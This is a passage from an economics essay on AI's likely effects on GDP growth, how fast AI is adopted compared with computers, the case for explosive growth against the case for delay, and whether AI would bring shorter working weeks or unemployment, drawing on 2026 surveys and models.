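*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and GDP to grow 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expected 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

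Respondents also made forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid case, AI can outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year in this case. They expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts in general attributed about half of such a decline, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

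A growth rate of 3.5% is far below the 15.4% of the extreme scenario, even though Karger and colleagues described a more capable AI. The figures differ partly because Karger and colleagues told respondents what AI could do and left them to judge how much firms would use it, while Korinek and colleagues assumed that firms would use it for 60% of the work it could do. If firms used it for only 20%, as in the modest scenario, the first three years of impressive capabilities would produce about a third as much TFP gain.

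Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will progress. Economists who expect slow growth therefore do not necessarily underestimate AI. The forecasts of two economists who both expect rapid progress may differ more than those of two who expect different rates of progress but agree about adoption and weak links.

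The survey appeared in March 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since. Respondents may now think the rapid case more likely, but that would not settle their main disagreement. Economists justified their forecasts partly by how long earlier general-purpose technologies took to raise growth, so it matters whether AI will take as long as computers did.

### Whether AI will repeat the experience of computers

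AI is spreading faster than computers did. AI Frontiers estimates that the economy took 40 years to absorb electricity and 20 to absorb computers. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 5% to 18% in less than two years. People can use a chatbot on equipment they already own, but most firms still use AI lightly.

A deeper difference is that AI might do the reorganising itself. Earlier computers could not redesign procedures or train staff, so firms had to make those investments themselves, and the resulting delay is central to the productivity J-curve. An AI system can draft procedures, write software that connects two departments and prepare paperwork for regulators.

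AI may also do some of the tasks that limit its benefits. The software company, for example, began using automated review when its human reviewers could not keep up. Computers in the 1980s, by contrast, produced more documents than managers could read and could not take over the reading.

Automating the second half of a job can save much more time than automating the first. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half her time writing code and half fixing it. If AI writes the code but she takes twice as long to fix code she did not write, she saves no time. Once AI can fix the code too, all her time is free. Someone who measured only the first stage would have wrongly concluded that AI could not save her time.

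Alex Imas and co-authors draw a related distinction between two thresholds, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*. AI crosses the first when it becomes competent at individual tasks such as writing and coding. Wages and prices then change gradually, and industries keep much the same structure. AI crosses the second when agents can coordinate work within a firm. Firms could then grow in new ways, and employment, wages and market concentration might change abruptly.

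Experience with computers is a better guide to the period before AI can coordinate work, when managers still have to fit it into their organisations. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models a later stage, in which AI reduces the cost of coordination, so each manager can supervise more people and firms create new tasks. The model shows how this change could work but does not predict when it will happen.

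### The cases for explosive growth and for delay

The case for explosive growth also assumes that weak links matter, but it leads to the opposite conclusion. In the table of free tasks, at an elasticity of 0.5, raising the free share from 20% to 50% multiplies output by about 2.5, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies output by 100. On this view, we should expect a long period of modest gains just before a very large one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth, because the last tasks to be automated are the last bottlenecks.

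Automating research could speed up the change. The number of human scientists grows slowly, but a company can run more AI researchers by buying more chips. If these AI researchers find ways to automate more tasks, output grows, which pays for more chips and more research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which this loop can lead to unlimited growth despite bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

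Jones and Tonetti's model includes the same loop, and they ran it with two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites 13% for 2040 in the fast case but expects at least 30%, thinking automation will happen sooner.

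Those who expect delay reply that the last tasks may take decades to automate. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Many are physical, such as rewiring an old building or helping a confused patient through the night. Others are legal. Even if AI reads scans more accurately than radiologists, a hospital still needs approval from regulators, payment from insurers and clarity about who is liable for a missed tumour.

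The need for physical work also limits how much AI can speed up research. According to EconoTimes, Ben Jones and co-authors estimated that AI could raise research output as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics if it did all the work that needs no physical activity. In chemistry and biology, where someone must still run experiments, they expected output to rise only three- or fourfold. Since new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, a temporary burst of research would raise growth only for a while.

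Both cases depend on how long the economy takes to get from the first large gains from automation to the last. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a long interval one of the more compelling reasons why explosive growth might not happen. The history of computers is good evidence that growth can stay slow as long as people do most of the essential work, but much weaker evidence about what would follow if machines could do nearly all of it, because computers have never come close to doing that much.

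Slow adoption and the need for physical work will probably limit growth until 2030, even if AI improves very quickly. Companies need time to build data centres and robots, and AI use would have to rise enormously from its current level to reach the extreme scenario. Longer forecasts depend less on these delays and more on whether any essential task will always need a person.

### How much free time people would choose

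Korinek and colleagues assume a fixed supply of labour, so the people in their model work less only when they lose their jobs. One can estimate how much free time workers might choose by using the long-run hours elasticity that Boppart and Krusell proposed, under which a 1% rise in pay goes with a 0.2% fall in hours.

Wages in the model rise less than GDP because a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. On average, they are 2.1% higher in the substantial scenario and 9.7% higher in the extreme one. The table shows the results for these wages. If wages instead rose as much as GDP, the substantial scenario's gain of 8.3% would shorten a 40-hour week by about 40 minutes, and the extreme scenario's 32% by just over two hours.

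| Change in a 40-hour week, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| If wages rose as much as GDP | −8 minutes | −38 minutes | −2 hours 11 minutes |
| At the average wage | −3 minutes | −10 minutes | −44 minutes |
| Cognitive occupations | −2 minutes | +1 minute | +59 minutes |
| All other occupations | −5 minutes | −27 minutes | −2 hours 15 minutes |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' hourly pay is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, so the same elasticity implies that those who still have jobs will want to work one hour more. Electricians, nurses' aides and other workers whose labour has become scarce earn 34% more and work over two hours less. The gain in leisure would therefore go mainly to people whose work AI cannot do.

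These are small changes. Without AI, pay in the model grows 1.67% a year, which would shorten the working week by about 48 minutes between 2024 and 2030 at the same elasticity. American hours have responded to pay only about half as strongly as that elasticity implies. The elasticity also describes changes over many decades, so a sudden rise in pay might have little effect on hours by 2030.

Some economists do not expect higher pay to reduce hours. In the main version of the model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a 1% rise in both pay and spending makes people want to work about 0.2% more, because the substitution effect is stronger than the income effect. If spending rises 1% and pay does not, the model predicts that hours fall by 0.3%. An AI boom could produce that combination if most of the gains went to capital and ordinary people owned a share of it.

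Esposito and Zhang cite studies of how lottery winnings affect earnings from work. For each extra dollar of unearned income, Swedish winners earned about 10 cents less from work, and American winners about 50 cents less. In the extreme scenario, after paying to replace worn-out equipment, owners of capital receive extra income equal to nearly 40% of what all workers would have earned without AI. If workers received this money in proportion to their pay and their hourly wages did not change, they would cut a 40-hour week by about an hour and a half at the Swedish rate and seven and a half hours at the American rate.

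Leisure could therefore depend more on who owns the capital than on how fast wages grow. Capital ownership is concentrated, however, and extra income for a wealthy shareholder does not let an office worker take more time off.

Very fast growth could bring much shorter weeks even at an elasticity of 0.2, but only if pay kept up with output. A 32-hour week would require pay to triple, and Keynes's 15-hour week would require it to rise about 135-fold. Pay would rise that much in 19 years if it grew 30% a year, but would take nearly three centuries at 1.67%. But growth of 30% a year probably requires machines to do almost all the work. Wages might then fall far behind output, and people would have plenty of free time even if they could not afford to work less.

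### Shorter weeks or unemployment

The economist Alex Tabarrok points out that an economy with 40% unemployment can have the same total hours of work as one with a three-day week (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). Sixty people working five days supply as much labour as 100 people working three. Most people would regard the unemployment as a catastrophe and the shorter week as a great improvement.

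This comparison is less dramatic in the extreme scenario. Unemployment rises from 3.8% to 11.9%, so employment falls by about 8%. Total hours would fall by the same amount if everyone kept their job and the average week shortened from 40 hours to about 36.5. Since the job losses are in cognitive occupations, workers in those occupations would have to take most of the cut in hours. Their unemployment rate rises from 2.9% to 17.9%, and shortening their week to about 34 hours would avoid the increase.

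Sharing the work would spread the loss of income among cognitive workers instead of leaving a few with no pay, but it would not restore that income. At the scenario's hourly wages, a cognitive worker on a 34-hour week would earn about a quarter less than without AI. The shorter week would be as attractive as Tabarrok's example suggests only if someone made up the difference. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare, would keep cognitive workers' total income at its no-AI level and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

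Whether AI shortens working time depends heavily on employers, because they set hours. A firm that needs 15% less labour can dismiss 15% of its staff or shorten everyone's week. Dismissals save the cost of training, managing and insuring each person, while shorter weeks keep experienced staff and avoid severance pay. If customers will buy more, the firm can instead keep its staff and hours and produce more. Michael Manos, the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Fortune that AI had cut eight hours of work to two and that he could now get 20 hours' worth of work done.

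How quickly pay adjusts also affects how many people lose their jobs. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that each year the pay of cognitive workers moves halfway towards the level that would keep them all employed. If pay adjusted at once, their unemployment rate would be only 2.6%, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, their wages would be 3% higher than without AI, but 24% of them would be unemployed. The model keeps the working week fixed, so it does not allow for shorter hours as an alternative to lower pay or job losses.

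The effect on working hours also depends on how quickly AI improves. Esposito and Zhang compared a sudden gain in AI's efficiency with the same gain spread over seven years. The sudden gain cut paid hours by 4.6% immediately, because firms needed fewer people before they had time to expand or launch new products. The gradual gain cut hours by only a quarter of a percent, and they recovered after about seven years.

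The computer era had a similar sequence. Between 1978 and 1998, American firms founded before 1978 cut a net 5.7 million jobs, while newer firms added 43 million. Industries more exposed to automation had lost jobs at older firms by the early 1980s, but there is only weak evidence that new firms later made up for those losses. Jobs at firms founded years later also could not help dismissed workers who needed work right away.

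Tabarrok is optimistic because annual hours per worker have fallen about 40% since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment. But that decline averaged about a third of a percent a year, slow enough for people to train for new occupations and for unions, employers and governments to change the standard week. In the extreme scenario, demand for cognitive workers falls much faster, by more than a fifth in under four years.

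He proposes an "AI dividend" of extra public holidays. Holidays would give free time to people whose employers would otherwise fill it with more work, and they are easier to introduce while pay is rising. They would do much less for people whose skills no employer wants, because giving everyone else a day off does not create jobs those people can do.
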